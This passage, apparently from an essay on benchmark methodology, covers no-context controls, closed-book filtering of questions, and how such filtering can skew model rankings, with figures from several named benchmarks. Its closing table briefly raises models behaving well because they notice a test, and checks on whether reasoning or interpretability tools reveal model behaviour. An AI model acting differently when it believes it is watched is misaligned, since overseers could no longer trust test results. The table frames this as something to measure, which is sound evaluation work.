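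Liu and colleagues did better by replacing the names in existing questions and passages. They then asked a language model each question three times without the passage and rejected the question if any answer was right. The three leading models correctly answered 1.4–17% of the remaining questions without the passage. The highest rates were on a set whose original questions have eight options, so guessing may explain most of those correct answers.

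The case files in *RECON* are invented as well, yet its closed-book filter still removed 12% of the questions. Lucky guesses may explain some of these removals. If three models guessed at random on a question with six options, they would produce the two right answers needed to trigger the filter about 7% of the time. *LiveBrowseComp* did check that models couldn't answer its recent questions closed-book, and many experiments can share that check until newer models come out.

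### If only the right answer matters

Claims such as "the system answers 90% of these questions correctly" or "system A is more accurate than system B on these questions" are valid without the control, because they don't depend on where the answers came from. A user who makes only these claims can reasonably say that it makes no difference whether a system read an answer or remembered it, as long as the answer is right.

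The objection doesn't hold for predictions about other kinds of questions. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 public questions correctly with documents. Without them it answers 70 correctly, and it gets the same 70 right with them. The documents therefore helped it with 20 of the 30 questions it didn't know. If a company uses the system on private files that the model has never seen, the best estimate of its accuracy from these figures is 20 out of 30, or 67%. A user who cares only about right answers would still want that estimate before relying on the 90%.

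Despite the objection, claims about why an answer was right still need the control. A company deciding whether to pay for a search tool needs to know how many correct answers the tool adds. A developer who monitors a model by reading its reasoning needs to know whether the reasoning affected what the model did, even when the model did the right thing.

### Removing the questions a model already knows

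Benchmark designers often deal with memory by discarding every question that a model answers closed-book. According to Brown and colleagues, MMStar and MMMU-Pro both started with a filter of this kind. Such filtering can make a benchmark depend more on its context, but it has several drawbacks.

Filters such as B-Clean, from Asadi and colleagues, also discard questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, so a designer who adds more models to be thorough will discard more good questions.

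Filtering also favors models that weren't used to choose which questions to remove. Suppose models A and B can each answer 50 of 100 questions without the document, and 30 of these are the same. With the document, each can also answer half of its other 50 questions, so both score 75%. If a designer removes the 50 questions that A can answer without the document, A gets 25 of the remaining 50 right, or 50%. B can answer 20 of those 50 without the document and 15 of the other 30 with it, so it scores 70%.

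*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the ranking of models could change depending on which model was used for filtering. It warns that a filtered test may be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter. *RECON* has a version of this problem because its main comparison includes the three models used for filtering alongside five others. The effect there is probably small because the filter removed so few questions.

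The filter also goes out of date. *Glasseek* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.5, on search questions without retrieval, and attributed the results to models' increasingly broad knowledge.

Designers may be unable to repeat the original procedure. The developers of TruthfulQA discarded many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that other GPT-3 models do much better on the part of the test that didn't go through this filter. Its researchers wanted to write matching new questions for the whole test, but had to leave out the filtered part because that version of GPT-3 was no longer available.

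Removing questions can also change what a benchmark covers. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. This widened the gap between one model's scores with and without the videos from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. But the rules also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the researchers released the result as a separate test.

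When an automatic method removed 100 questions from MMMU, the gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Random removals produced gaps between 4.6 and 8.8 points, so the method had no detectable benefit. Without that comparison, the increase might have looked like an improvement. Every paper that filters its questions should compare the result with random removal.

*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), a benchmark of 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, kept most of the questions that models could answer closed-book. The project originally limited such questions to 25% of the benchmark. Khudov then compared a panel of three models with human judgments on a 50-question sample. The panel classified about 83% of the questions as solvable without the source facts, while humans classified about 12% that way. Khudov raised the limit to 50% after concluding that the panel overcounted such questions.

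The comparison doesn't establish that. If the models picked the right answers, they could answer those questions, no matter how few a person could answer. Luck would have inflated the models' figure somewhat, since at least two of three models guessing among four options would be right on 16% of questions. The human figure of 12% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it probably reflects a judgment about which questions need their source rather than a test score.

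Khudov also cites a Cohen's κ of 0.007 between the panel and the human judgments, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This low value mostly reflects the difference between the two percentages. When the panel counts 83% of the questions and the human counts 12%, κ can't exceed about 0.05, even if the panel solved every question that the human did.

The panel may even have undercounted the questions that models can answer closed-book. It flagged 1,601 in the final benchmark, and Khudov describes the other 1,665 as source-grounded. But two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and o3, got about 70% of those 1,665 right, possibly without seeing the source facts. Khudov describes giving the models the questions and collecting a one-letter answer, but doesn't mention giving them the facts.

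Still, Khudov had a good reason to keep the flagged questions and label them. Dropping them would have removed nearly half the benchmark and left only the questions that this particular panel couldn't answer closed-book. If the benchmark is meant to measure a model's knowledge of wine, it should count closed-book answers, and no limit is necessary. A limit would make sense only if the scores were meant to show how well models use the source facts.

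### What papers report

No survey seems to have counted how many papers include a no-context control. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 32% of the papers compared models with people and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, but they didn't ask about no-context baselines. *HumanVQA* recorded 14 details about each of 101 vision benchmarks and found human baselines for 49, but it didn't record whether anyone had tested the models without the images.

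The table lists the controls that common claims require. A result in the last column counts against a claim only if the experiment had enough questions to detect a difference.

| Claim | Required control | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching gave the model answers it lacked | The same questions without tools | It answers just as many correctly |
| This score measures reading | The same questions without the documents | The score is about the same |
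| The model relied on this passage for this answer | A plausible edit to the passage that supports a different answer | The model keeps its original answer, with no other passage supporting it |
| The model needed what it wrote in its reasoning | A run without reasoning, and one with filler of the same length | It gives the same answer in either run |
| The model recognizes tests by their purpose | Tests and real requests in each format, from several sources | Its classifications follow the format |
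| The model behaved well because it noticed the test | A changed cue, compared with a matched neutral change | Both changes have the same effect |
| A tool revealed what the model was thinking | The same overseer with the model's input text but without the tool | The overseer does just as well |
| A debate helped the judge find the right answer | The same judge without the debate | The judge is right just as often |
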